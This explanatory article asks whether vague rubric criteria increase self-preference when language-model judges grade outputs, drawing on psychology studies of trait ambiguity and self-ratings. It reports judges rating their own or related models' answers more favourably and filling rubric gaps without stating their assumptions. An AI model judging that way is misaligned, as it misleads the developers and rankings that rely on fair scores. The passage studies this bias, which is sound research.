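# Rubric vagueness and self-preference when language models judge their own outputs

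## Model judges, rubrics and what makes a criterion vague

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers also use these models to grade text, usually text written by other language models, and a model in that role is called a judge. Judges have replaced human raters for much of this work because they are cheap and fast, and a developer comparing several models may have thousands of answers to score. The scores are used in public rankings and in training, where a model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

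Model judges have a known tendency to rate their own answers, and answers from closely related models, more generously than other judges do. A loosely worded standard such as "communicates well" might make this worse, because the judge can count whatever its own answers do as good communication. A standard such as "contains no commas" leaves little room for generosity.

### What a judge does

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) breaks a rating task into an output to rate, instructions for rating it, and a fixed set of permitted ratings. The instructions often include a rubric, a written set of criteria, each of which is one requirement the output should meet. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that rubrics come from education. The practice of sorting them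 by level of detail does too. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric yields a series of yes/no verdicts on whether the output meets each criterion.

In practice judges work in three formats. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran all three with the same criteria:

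- In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The choice can depend on which answer comes first, so Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted contradictory results as a tie.
- In direct scoring the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Pombal and colleagues asked for the fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3". Other studies use a scale: Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had judges score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.
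- In criterion-by-criterion grading the judge sees one answer and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. A program then combines the verdicts into a score.

The verdicts on each criterion are usually combined using weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the score as w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ, where each v is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.7. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants with 48,562 criteria, instead uses points from −10 to +10, which are not shown to the judge.

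*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes/no verdicts because human annotators can reproduce them, whereas graded scores need a scale and a good deal of subjective calibration. The yes/no format does not make the criterion itself clearer, though, so "communicates well" is as vague with a yes/no verdict as with a score from 0 to 5.

### Deserved and undeserved favour

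Self-preference occurs when a judge rates its own output above another model's, whatever the reason. Some self-preference is justified. Suppose two models answer "What is 17 × 6?" and one of them judges the answers. If the judge wrote 102 and its rival wrote 112, a vote for its own answer is correct. If the answers are swapped, a vote for its own answer is a mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call the first kind of vote legitimate and the second harmful. A study that counts both as bias will make the best models look the most biased, because they have the most correct answers to vote for.

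A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may not be biased, because a judge that cannot multiply might have voted for 112 whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines self-preference bias as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 70% of the time and for another model's wrong answer 60% of the time, ten percentage points are bias and the other 60 are due to poor arithmetic.

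Open-ended questions have no answer key, but one can still compare how different judges rank the same answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, and the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers first on average. Opus still placed its own answers 0.97 of a place higher than the other judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons, but it placed its answers 0.73 of a place higher than the other judges did. The two models' biases were therefore roughly similar in size despite their very different win rates. This comparison relies on the opinions of other models, though, and a judge that disagrees with the rest is sometimes right. Physicians had not finished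 reviewing the answers.

A judge can also favour outputs similar to its own. Chen and colleagues include this in a broader sense of self-preference, but they test only the narrow sense, which is limited to the judge's own outputs. Similar outputs include those from the same developer's model family, such as Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, and those from models trained on data the judge generated or curated. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies only favour within a family, using judges that never score their own outputs. Pombal and colleagues caution that most models probably share some training data or descent, and that there is no settled way to measure relatedness. The "unrelated" models in a comparison may therefore be more closely related than they look, which would make a bias appear smaller than it is.

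### Three ways to be vague

A criterion is vague, in the broad sense, if competent readers could apply it differently. Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have had a headache for three days and asks whether to see a doctor. The reply is 130 words long, advises waiting two more days, and lists some warning signs.

A verifiable criterion, such as "contains no commas", is one that a program or an answer key can check, so it is not vague. *RubricHub* (2026) separates these criteria from the rest. It uses fixed rules to check things like format and word count, and a model to assess qualities such as tone or depth of reasoning.

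"Is direct" has several meanings. It could mean that the reply opens with its answer or that it does not soften bad news, and the headache reply might do one and not the other. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this ambiguity in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. Their example is "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. They find the same ambiguity in the broad principles that developers use in training, such as a rule to avoid "biased" answers. Stating which meaning applies removes the ambiguity.

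"Is short" has one meaning but a fuzzy boundary. Twenty words is short and a thousand is not, but 130 could be judged either way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reserve the word "vagueness" for this case and compare it to "tall", since no particular height makes a person tall. A definition does not help much here, but a cut-off such as "at most 100 words" does, although it makes some verdicts near the line arbitrary. Many words have several meanings as well as a fuzzy boundary. Even after a rubric's author has fixed "harmful" to mean emotional harm, the judge still has to decide borderline cases.

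The criterion "Is short and covers the warning signs" adds a third problem, which remains even if the author makes both halves exact. If one reply is under 100 words but omits a sign, and another lists every sign but runs long, which is better depends on weights that nobody has stated. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, in which two responses answer the question "How can I get to campus?" The first names two ways to travel and mentions cost. The second picks one option and stays within twelve words. Each passes two of the four criteria. If the two criteria the first response passes are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin. Both sets of weights are consistent with the rubric, so the rubric doesn't determine which response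 is better.

Judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict and the rubric has no rule for trade-offs. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 200 such conflicts, each in both orders, and it picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgements. In 119 of those 176, it did not state the assumption behind its choice. When an explicit rule said that a response wins only if it is better on some criterion and worse on none, the model picked a winner in 0 of 400. The required output format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. The experiment cannot reveal self-preference, because a program composed the responses. It does show that judges can fill gaps in a rubric without saying so, and a bias towards their own answers could affect how they fill them.

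A judge that grades each criterion separately doesn't set the weights between criteria, but it still has to weigh the many qualities covered by a single criterion such as "communicates well".

### Subjectivity and difficulty

Subjectivity often accompanies vagueness and is easy to mistake for it. A criterion is subjective when informed people disagree about whether it is met. Two doctors might read the criterion "the advice to wait two more days is worth the risk" in the same way, know the same facts, and still give different verdicts because one of them tolerates more risk. Better wording would not resolve their disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues try to separate real differences between raters from lapses of attention and from the effect of making a rater choose "yes" or "no" when both seem reasonable.

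Raw disagreement is a poor gauge of how vague a criterion is, as data from HealthBench show. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes/no verdicts by physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases. Which criterion they were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. This distinction also explains only about 3% of the variation, most of which is specific to the case and remains unexplained. Sorting criteria into "objective" and "subjective" is therefore different from sorting them by vagueness, although the two probably overlap.

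The other property is difficulty, which can vary even when a criterion's meaning stays the same. "Contains no commas" means the same thing for a reply of 3,000 words as for one of 130, but a judge has more chances to miss a comma in the longer reply. Pombal and colleagues turned software tests into criteria of the form "this program passes this test". These are unambiguous, but a judge that only reads the program has to work out what it would do. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave the correct verdict on 46% of them, which is worse than chance, compared with 89% on simple checkable instructions such as "no commas". On HealthBench, where many criteria concern matters such as tone, it agreed with the reference verdict 71% of the time. That reference was a majority vote of five larger models, not a program, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they still show that a judge can make many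 errors on a perfectly clear criterion.

"Communicates well" has all of these problems. It might refer to easy words, a kind tone or a sensible order. Each has a fuzzy boundary, and their relative weights are unspecified. Doctors who agreed on all of that could still disagree about how much reassurance a worried person should get, and it is hard to tell from the text whether that person would understand the reply. Real rubrics contain similar criteria. One of the five that Ansari and colleagues gave their judges reads, in full, "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?"

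### The question

The test for bias is whether the gap between a judge's treatment of its own or similar outputs and its treatment of other models' outputs grows as the criterion gets vaguer. More errors overall under vague criteria would be unsurprising and would not be evidence of bias. The following invented figures illustrate the difference, using the share of failing answers that a judge wrongly passes.

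| Criterion | Other models' answers | Its own answers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| Vague, more error only | 30% | 32% | 2 points | 1.07 |
| Vague, error scaled up | 30% | 36% | 6 points | 1.2 |
| Vague, more bias | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |

In the second row, the judge has become three times as unreliable towards other models but no more partial to itself. The last row shows what a real effect of vagueness would look like. The third row is ambiguous because the gap widens as a difference but stays the same as a ratio. This ambiguity affects the evidence because Roytburg and colleagues measure a difference and Pombal and colleagues measure a ratio, so the same behaviour could count as a widening by one measure and not by the other.

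Showing that a judge wrongly passed an answer requires a reference verdict, and the vaguer the criterion, the harder it is to defend any reference verdict as correct. Ansari and colleagues avoid the need for one by comparing judges on the same text. Their result is an early reason to doubt the hypothesis, since the bias averaged 1.22 places with their five criteria and 1.26 with none. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because psychologists have found that people rate themselves more favourably on a trait the more kinds of behaviour the trait word can describe.

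## Experiments on people: ambiguous traits and self-ratings

Most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. This could be true if a few very bad professors pulled the average down, although the paper says it "cannot possibly be true". Don Moore, in *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, repeats a colleague's observation that more than 99% of people have more legs than average, because the few people with fewer than two legs lower the average.

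The psychologist Ola Svenson avoided this problem in 1981 by asking drivers in the United States and Sweden to place themselves in one of ten equal groups ranked by skill. Only half of all drivers can belong in the top five groups, but according to Moore, 93% of the Americans and 68% of the Swedes put themselves there.

Even that doesn't prove that any driver was wrong, because drivers may disagree about what skill is. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy "Better-than-Average" Effects* describes a father who valued caution and a son who values quick reactions and brakes late. Each would call himself the better driver. Suppose the father scores 9 out of 10 for caution and 5 for reactions, and the son scores the reverse. If the father gives caution 80% of the weight, he rates himself 8.2 and his son 5.8. If the son gives reactions 80% of the weight, he rates himself 8.2 and his father 5.8.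 Neither is mistaken about how either of them drives, and with equal weights they would both score 7.

In psychology, trait ambiguity is the range of behaviours a trait word can describe. "Good driver" can describe many, while "punctual" describes little beyond arriving on time. If people define traits in ways that suit them, they should rate themselves most favourably on the most ambiguous traits.

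### The 1989 studies

Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested this prediction in the four studies of *Ambiguity and self-evaluation* (1989). Two of the studies compared different traits and found that people's self-ratings were more self-serving when a trait could describe a wider range of behaviour. In a later summary of the result, Dunning and colleagues wrote that people showed no discernible bias on traits that describe a narrow range of behaviour, such as punctuality.

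Trait words differ in more than their ambiguity. "Sophisticated" may be easier to live up to than "punctual", more desirable, or harder for anyone else to check. To address this, the third study varied how many criteria participants could use when they rated themselves. When more criteria were available, participants said that both positive and negative traits described them better.

The result for negative traits fits poorly with the idea that people simply choose whatever definition flatters them, because someone who wanted to look good would use the extra criteria to escape an unpleasant label. A simpler explanation may fit better. When people consider whether a word describes them, they look for a way in which it does, and a longer list gives them more chances to find one. A person might not count as stubborn if the only criterion is refusing to change plans, but might if the list also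 includes never asking for directions. On desirable traits, the same search would produce a flattering rating even if the person weren't trying to look good.

The fourth study looked at whose criteria people use. Some participants listed the evidence and criteria they had in mind before rating themselves, which made no difference to their ratings. Ratings fell when participants had to use a list that somebody else had written. People were probably already using their own criteria, so writing them down changed nothing, whereas another person's list no longer favoured their particular strengths. Making a standard explicit may therefore do little if the people being rated write it, which is also a reason to ask who wrote a model judge's rubric. The lower ratings weren't necessarily more accurate, though, because another person's list could leave out a participant's strength that really does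 belong to the trait.

### Drivers and their definitions

In *I am a better driver than you think*, Roy and Liersch (2013) ran four experiments with students at the University of California, San Diego, to examine how people's definitions of a trait relate to their self-ratings. Students rated their own driving as a percentile, where 50 means better than half of other people, and then gave the percentile they thought others would assign them. In the first experiment, 88 students put themselves at 70.4 on average but expected others to put them at 65.2.

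The same students ranked seven driving skills by importance, once for themselves and once as they thought others would. The two rankings correlated only moderately, at 0.56 on average. Students also scored themselves from 0 to 100 on each skill, averaging 81.2 on the skill they considered most important and 63.3 on the one they considered least important. When Roy and Liersch sorted the same scores by how important students thought others would consider each skill, the averages were much closer, at 75.9 for the most important skill and 72.2 for the least.

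The next two experiments made the standard more specific. In one, some students rated a single skill, such as braking or signalling, instead of driving in general. In the other, some students received a definition of driving ability, and another group had to use it.

| What students rated | Own rating | Rating expected from others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in general (second experiment) | 66.6 | 60.6 | 6.0 |
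| One specific skill | 63.8 | 61.4 | 2.4 |
| Driving in general (third experiment) | 72.4 | 67.0 | 5.4 |
| Driving, with a definition given | 71.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| Driving, with the definition used | 69.3 | 68.0 | 1.3 |

Requiring students to use a definition removed most of the gap, while only giving them one left it almost unchanged. Similarly, in the last of the 1989 studies, ratings changed only when participants had to apply criteria other than their own.

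However, the experiments are weaker evidence that clear standards make people more modest. The students' own ratings fell by only about three points in each case, too little to distinguish from chance with groups of about 80 to 100. Students who rated a specific skill or used the supplied definition still placed themselves well above the 50th percentile. The gap between their own ratings and those they expected from others shrank partly because the expected ratings rose slightly. Both ratings were the students' own opinions, since nobody else rated their driving.

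Roy and Liersch conclude that people seem to know that others define good driving differently. This makes simple self-deception a less convincing explanation, because people who can predict that others would dispute their self-rating, and why, are at least partly aware of the objection.

### Using the same standards on others

People also apply their own definitions when they judge others. Dunning and colleagues describe earlier work on leadership in which people who called themselves ambitious and persistent considered those qualities more important in a leader than other people did. People who called themselves pleasant and friendly likewise gave more weight to those qualities. Dunning and Cohen (1992) also found that people use egocentric standards when they judge others' traits and abilities. Differing definitions can do more harm here than in the example of the two drivers. The father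 harms no one by thinking he drives well by his own standard, but if he were a driving examiner, he might fail his son.

In *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, Dunning and McElwee (1995) found across five studies that people who rated themselves differently on a trait also tended to associate different behaviour with it. People who described themselves as dominant emphasised the desirable side of dominance, while those who described themselves as not dominant emphasised the undesirable side. Both groups therefore defined the word in a way that reflected well on them. For example, the first group might picture someone taking charge in a crisis, and the second a colleague who interrupts.

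Hayes and Dunning (1997) compared people's self-ratings with ratings by their peers and found less agreement on ambiguous traits. Uniform boasting would not cause this, because adding ten points to everyone's self-rating would leave the correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings unchanged. We would expect lower agreement if each person used a different definition, but also if people were less sure how to apply ambiguous words and their ratings were noisier. Low agreement alone is therefore not evidence that people favour themselves.

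### Do people choose flattering definitions?

Psychologists disagree about why people's definitions suit them so well. On the unmotivated account, this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering answer. Dunning and colleagues favour the motivated account, but they illustrate the unmotivated one with city and rural drivers, who face different demands, learn different ideas of good driving, and then try to live up to them. Roy and Liersch cite two economic versions of the argument. Van den Steen (2004) proposes that people put more effort into the skills they consider important, and Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005) propose that people develop the abilities that fit their needs. For example, someone who delivers pizzas in Alaska has good reason both to value driving well on ice and to be good at it.

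On the motivated account, people want to think well of themselves and arrive at definitions that let them do so. Kunda (1987) found that people explaining why somebody's marriage had lasted gave more weight to attributes they shared with that person. In another of Kunda's studies, students who planned to attend professional school explained a person's success there in self-serving ways, while students with no such plans did not. But those planning to attend may also have been better students, and a good student can reasonably use themselves as a model of what one is like.

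Dunning and colleagues tried to settle the matter by assigning people at random to conditions that did or did not put their self-esteem at risk:

- In the first experiment, 16 students expected to play a therapist in front of others and 16 expected only to watch. They all read about a successful therapist, who was, among other things, tall, a youngest child and active in student organisations, and rated how much each characteristic had contributed to the therapist's success. Those who expected to perform rated the characteristics they shared with the therapist 0.47 standard deviations higher than those they did not share. Observers showed no such preference.
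- In the second experiment, 24 students took a word test that they believed was about to become part of graduate admissions exams. Some took an easy version and learned that they were in the top 15% nationally, while others took a hard version and learned that they were in the bottom 30%. They then filled in a supposedly unrelated questionnaire about why a couple had stayed married for 25 years. After failing, students rated characteristics they shared with the married person 0.67 standard deviations higher than others. After succeeding, the difference was only 0.11.
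- In the third experiment, 20 students took the same test and then rated strangers, each described by five traits, on qualities such as leadership and creativity. One stranger's traits came from those the student had earlier marked as most like them, and another's from those marked as least like them. After failing, students gave the similar stranger 5.2 out of 7 on average and the dissimilar one 4.1. After succeeding, they gave 4.5 and 4.6.

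The third experiment controlled for the possibility that similar strangers got better ratings simply because most people describe themselves with attractive traits. Each student also rated two strangers whose descriptions were based on another participant's self-description. Here failure made no difference, with the stranger who resembled that participant getting 4.5 and the dissimilar one 4.6. The students therefore favoured people who resembled them in particular. They had described themselves one to two weeks earlier, so they could not have adjusted their self-descriptions to match the traits they had just praised.

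These experiments are better designed than Kunda's, but they are very small and were stopped early. Dunning and colleagues write that the participants in all three were meant to be only a first wave, but that they stopped testing when they found the predicted effects were already statistically significant. Checking results along the way and stopping when they look good makes false positives more likely. The p-value for the key comparison in each experiment was also only slightly below the usual 5% threshold. The combined result of the three is much stronger, but early stopping affects it too.

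If the results hold, they are difficult to explain by habit alone. Random assignment should have given the two groups in each experiment similar backgrounds and ideas about therapists or marriage, yet only the threatened group favoured its own characteristics. This suggests people can construct a flattering definition on the spot. Dunning and colleagues were surprised to find almost no effect in the other groups, since earlier studies had often found self-serving definitions without any deliberate threat. None of the three experiments varied how ambiguous the trait was, so they don't show whether the students could have done the same with a clear trait.

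Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, varied how specific the standard of assessment was and how clearly the trait was defined. They distinguish believing that one is better than average, which is a loose comparison, from overplacement, which means placing oneself higher relative to others than one really stands. Motivation inflated people's belief that they were better than average. But a more specific standard of assessment reduced or removed this effect in the first experiment, as did a clearer definition of the trait in the next two. In a later experiment, vague traits let people create their own definitions and see themselves as better than others in their own ways.

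Moore argues that if people were deluding themselves, they should exaggerate most about whatever matters most to them. Moore and colleagues found that pattern only when both the skill and the way of measuring it were vague. Overplacement is also not just boasting to the researcher, since paying people for accurate answers falls far short of eliminating it.

The two sets of experiments can be reconciled. Dunning and colleagues found that increasing the motive to look good shifted people's definitions, and Logg and colleagues found that clarifying the standard removed most of the motive's influence. Both results would follow if the wish to look good works largely by affecting how people read a vague standard, since a clear one leaves less room for interpretation. The two groups still differ over how much of the effect is due to motive. Logg and colleagues found that task difficulty affected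 self-assessments more consistently than motivation did, and they suspect that earlier research exaggerated the role of motivation because it relied on vague traits and measures. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), who followed the same respondents across several domains and over time, concluded that common motivated and cognitive processes can explain overconfidence.

Dunning and McElwee's paper contains evidence for both accounts. When they led people to change their self-descriptions in self-serving ways, people tended to do it by revising their idea of the trait, which fits the motivated account. But just bringing good or bad examples of dominant behaviour to mind also changed how dominant people said they were, and that effect doesn't require a motive.

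### Hard tasks

Kruger (1999) found that people rate themselves above average at driving a car and riding a bicycle, but below average at juggling and computer programming. The harder the ability, the worse people thought they were compared with others. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) repeated the study in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*. FORRT's database of replications records the attempt as successful, with 756 participants, in its entry *Lake Wobegon be gone!*.

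Kruger attributes this to people thinking mostly about themselves when asked to compare themselves with others. People's ratings of their own ability predicted how they compared themselves with others better than their ratings of other people's ability did. For example, someone who can barely juggle concludes that they are below average because they forget that hardly anyone else can juggle either.

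*Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (Moore and Small, 2007) offers an explanation that assumes only that people know more about themselves than about others. Suppose you expect people to score about 7 out of 10 on a quiz, and you score 9. You might reasonably conclude that the quiz was easier than you expected and raise your estimate for everyone else to 8, which still puts you a point above average. If everybody does well and reasons like this, most people will think they are above average. If the quiz is hard and you score 3, you might lower your estimate for others to 5 and think you are below average. The quiz has an answer key, so the effect doesn't depend on ambiguity, and the reasoning doesn't involve vanity.

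People can also overrate themselves without overrating themselves compared with others, and vice versa. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but mistakenly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate how well they did but mistakenly believe they did better than others.

Making a standard clearer can also make it harder to meet, which complicates any comparison between vague and clear standards. For example, fewer people can say they have never invented an excuse to get out of a dinner than can say they are honest. If self-ratings fell when "honest" became "has never invented an excuse", the cause could be difficulty rather than clarity. This is plausible because, in two of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, self-assessments depended on how difficult a desirable trait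 was to possess and how difficult a set of maths and logic problems was.

### Honesty and intelligence

Moral traits are another difficulty for the ambiguity explanation. Allison, Messick and Goethals (1989) found that people claim a greater advantage over others in moral traits such as honesty than in abilities such as intelligence. This could be because honesty is more ambiguous or harder to check. Van Lange and Sedikides (1998) tested part of this explanation and found that people regard honesty as harder to verify than intelligence, but that this difference did not explain why they claim a greater advantage in honesty.

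Liang, Dondeyne and colleagues (2024), in *Moral vs Agentic Self-Superiority and Self-Esteem*, examined many more traits in two preregistered studies of Belgian students. They compared moral traits, such as loyalty, with agentic traits, such as creativity and persistence, which help people achieve their own goals. In the second study, 316 students rated themselves on a scale from −3 (much less than the average peer) to +3 (much more), reversed for negative traits. They rated themselves 1.02 on moral traits and 0.23 on agentic ones. They also found moral traits slightly less ambiguous than agentic ones (3.56 compared with 3.95 out of 7), the opposite of what we would expect if ambiguity explained the higher moral self-ratings.

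The students considered moral traits harder to verify, but this didn't explain the difference either. Among positive traits, they claimed less superiority on those that were harder to verify, the opposite of what one would expect if people exaggerate most where nobody can check. Liang and colleagues suggest instead that morality matters more to people's view of themselves, or that having to compare one's morality with other people's is itself threatening.

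Their second study also separated two meanings of "ambiguous" that researchers often conflate. A trait can be open to interpretation, so that people understand it differently, or it can be broad, so that it applies to many kinds of behaviour in many situations. Breadth is closer to what Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg meant. Participants claimed more superiority on positive traits that were broader, but not on those that were more open to interpretation. This supports the 1989 studies only modestly, because breadth made no significant difference for negative traits. The first study, of 134 students, defined ambiguity as covering many types of behaviour and found no significant relationship for positive or negative traits. The evidence is also correlational, and the analysis was designed to explain the gap between moral and agentic traits, not to compare traits in general.

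### Objective ratings and replications

A chess rating leaves much less room for interpretation than "good driver". UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of tournament players designed partly to answer the objection that people choose whatever criteria suit them. The players knew their official ratings and what those ratings meant, but still overrated themselves. So people can overrate themselves even when the measure is clear, public and familiar.

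It may not remove all the ambiguity, however. *Self-Other Biases in Judgments of Ambiguous Performance and Corresponding Ability* (2002) points out that a performance can be easy to measure but still leave the person's ability unclear. A chess player can accept that their rating is 1,500 and still believe they are stronger than that, perhaps because they have improved recently or keep losing games they should have won.

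The better-than-average effect itself is almost certainly real. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues (2020) for the conclusion that most people view themselves as better than others. Ziano, Mok and Feldman, in *Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect*, repeated a classic study with 1,573 American participants and 149 traits. They confirmed that people consider desirable traits more descriptive of themselves than of others, especially traits they can control.

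The role of ambiguity is less well established. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 1989 studies. The best later support comes from the experiments by Logg and colleagues, which varied how clearly a trait was defined instead of comparing different trait words.

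## What the human findings predict for model judges

Model judges have no known self-esteem to protect, so the experiments in which Dunning and colleagues made students feel like failures have no obvious counterpart for models. The explanation that doesn't involve motivation applies to models more easily. Like the city and rural drivers, a language model might have learned one idea of what is good, and it might use that idea both to write and to judge.

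Suppose training has left a model with a habit of writing long, thorough replies, and it writes one to a question about a headache. If it is later asked which of two replies to that question "communicates well", it can treat thoroughness as the deciding quality, because the phrase doesn't rule that out. It then picks the longer reply, which is its own. It can do this without wanting to win or knowing that it wrote the reply. We can call this the shared-standard account.

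A commenter on a forum post about the paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests a similar process, in which a judge implicitly answers the question again and compares the answer it is judging with its own. Two runs of the same model tend to agree more than two different models do, so the judge approves its own answers more often. The commenter expects that one person answering on two occasions would also agree more than two different people would.

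On the rival author-knowledge account, a judge favours a text because it recognises the text as its own. The paper under discussion supports a version of this, since it links the favouritism to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The judge doesn't seem to need a label to favour its own text. When Ansari and colleagues added the authors' names to answers to 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Without a label, a judge could still recognise its own style.

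Vagueness could increase bias on both the shared-standard and author-knowledge accounts, because even a judge biased towards its own text needs a criterion loose enough to let it favour that text. If an unrelated model's answer happens to fit the judge's standard, the shared-standard account predicts that this answer will benefit too, while the author-knowledge account predicts that it will benefit only if the judge mistakes it for its own.

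### Do judges have standards of their own?

The shared-standard account requires judges to differ in what they value, and there is good evidence that they do. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of responses, once overall and then separately on 87 qualities such as clarity, warmth and level of detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. The judges apparently agreed on how the plans differed but disagreed about which difference mattered more.

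This pattern was common. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. That figure overstates their agreement because it counts only comparisons where each judge's answer stayed the same after the responses swapped places, and only 22% of comparisons met that condition. Without this filter, judges agreed about as often on individual qualities (76.5%) as on the overall winner (76.7%).

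Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave each quality by finding the weights that best predicted its overall choices. Each judge's estimates were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

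This evidence supports only half of the shared-standard account. Cao and colleagues estimated the weights from models' judgments, not their writing, so the weights don't show that a judge that weights empathy heavily also writes empathetic answers.

### A model with two qualities

The following model illustrates how different weights could produce favour. The numbers are invented. Let v (here for vagueness, not for a verdict) be the room the rubric leaves, from 0 if it settles everything to 1 if it settles nothing. Then:

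score = (1 − v) × score under the stated weights + v × score under the judge's own weights

Judge J writes thorough answers that score 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.3 for concision. Its rival K does the reverse. The rubric weights the two qualities equally, but J's own weights are 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for concision. A third model writes much as J does. J scores all three answers as follows:

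| Author of the answer | Thoroughness | Concision | v = 0 | v = 0.25 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge J | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Similar model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Rival K | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The three answers tie under a fully specified rubric. J's lead over K grows from 0.06 when v is 0.25 to 0.24 when v is 1, even though J reads every answer correctly and ignores who wrote it.

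J can also prefer an answer that is worse by the rubric. If the stated weights were 0.4 for thoroughness and 0.6 for concision, K's answer should score 0.12 higher than J's, but J would still pick its own once v exceeded one third.

Under the shared-standard account, a vague rubric alone isn't enough to produce self-preference. A judge whose own weighting of the criteria matches the stated weighting gains nothing from a vague rubric, and a judge that rewards concision but can't write concisely would mark down its own outputs. The account therefore allows for some judges that score their own outputs more harshly than others'.

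The formula covers unstated weights, and it can cover a word with several meanings if we treat each meaning as a separate quality. It fits fuzzy boundaries less well. In those cases, the judge's habits may affect where it draws the line. For example, a model whose replies usually run to 130 words may count a 130-word reply as short.

Results from Pan and colleagues complicate the model in three ways:

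- Judges may not fill gaps with weights of their own. Six open-weight models, with their reasoning modes off or absent, saw only which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. Across all six models, 577 of their unsupported choices stayed the same when the order changed, and every one went to the response that was better on more criteria. A rule that every judge shares gives none of them an advantage. But these judges never saw the responses themselves, so any preference for a style had nothing to act on.
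- The rubric doesn't fix v by itself. The instructions had told those six models not to count criteria and to name no winner when criteria conflicted. They still named one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In a separate test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.
- Judges can also read the qualities themselves differently. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements where four people had all found that each response was better in some way. It had followed the rule correctly every time, but on its own assessment of how helpful, truthful and harmless the responses were. Exact weights can't prevent that.

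### Five predictions

1. **Broad criteria widen the gap** between a judge's treatment of its own answers and of other models' answers. In the example, J's lead over K is 0.24 × v, so halving v halves the lead. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias with five criteria as with none, which counts against this, but their test was weak. The criteria were broad, and the instructions said that the ranking need not follow the scores. The rankings with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs, so adding the criteria may hardly have changed v. The choice of judge mattered much more. With the same criteria, the bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair test should therefore compare broad and narrow criteria using the same judge.

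2. **Criteria on which judges disagree are riskier.** If K judged with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it would put itself ahead by as much as J puts J ahead, so disagreement and favour would grow together. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping criteria with low agreement between judges reduced bias on simple checkable instructions. Those criteria were clear, so the disagreement probably came from difficulty rather than vagueness. *Autorubric* (2026) found the least agreement between two judges on "nice-to-have" criteria, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for more important ones. High agreement doesn't make a criterion safe, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings it tested. Noisy labels could explain this, but so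 could a leaning that the judges share.

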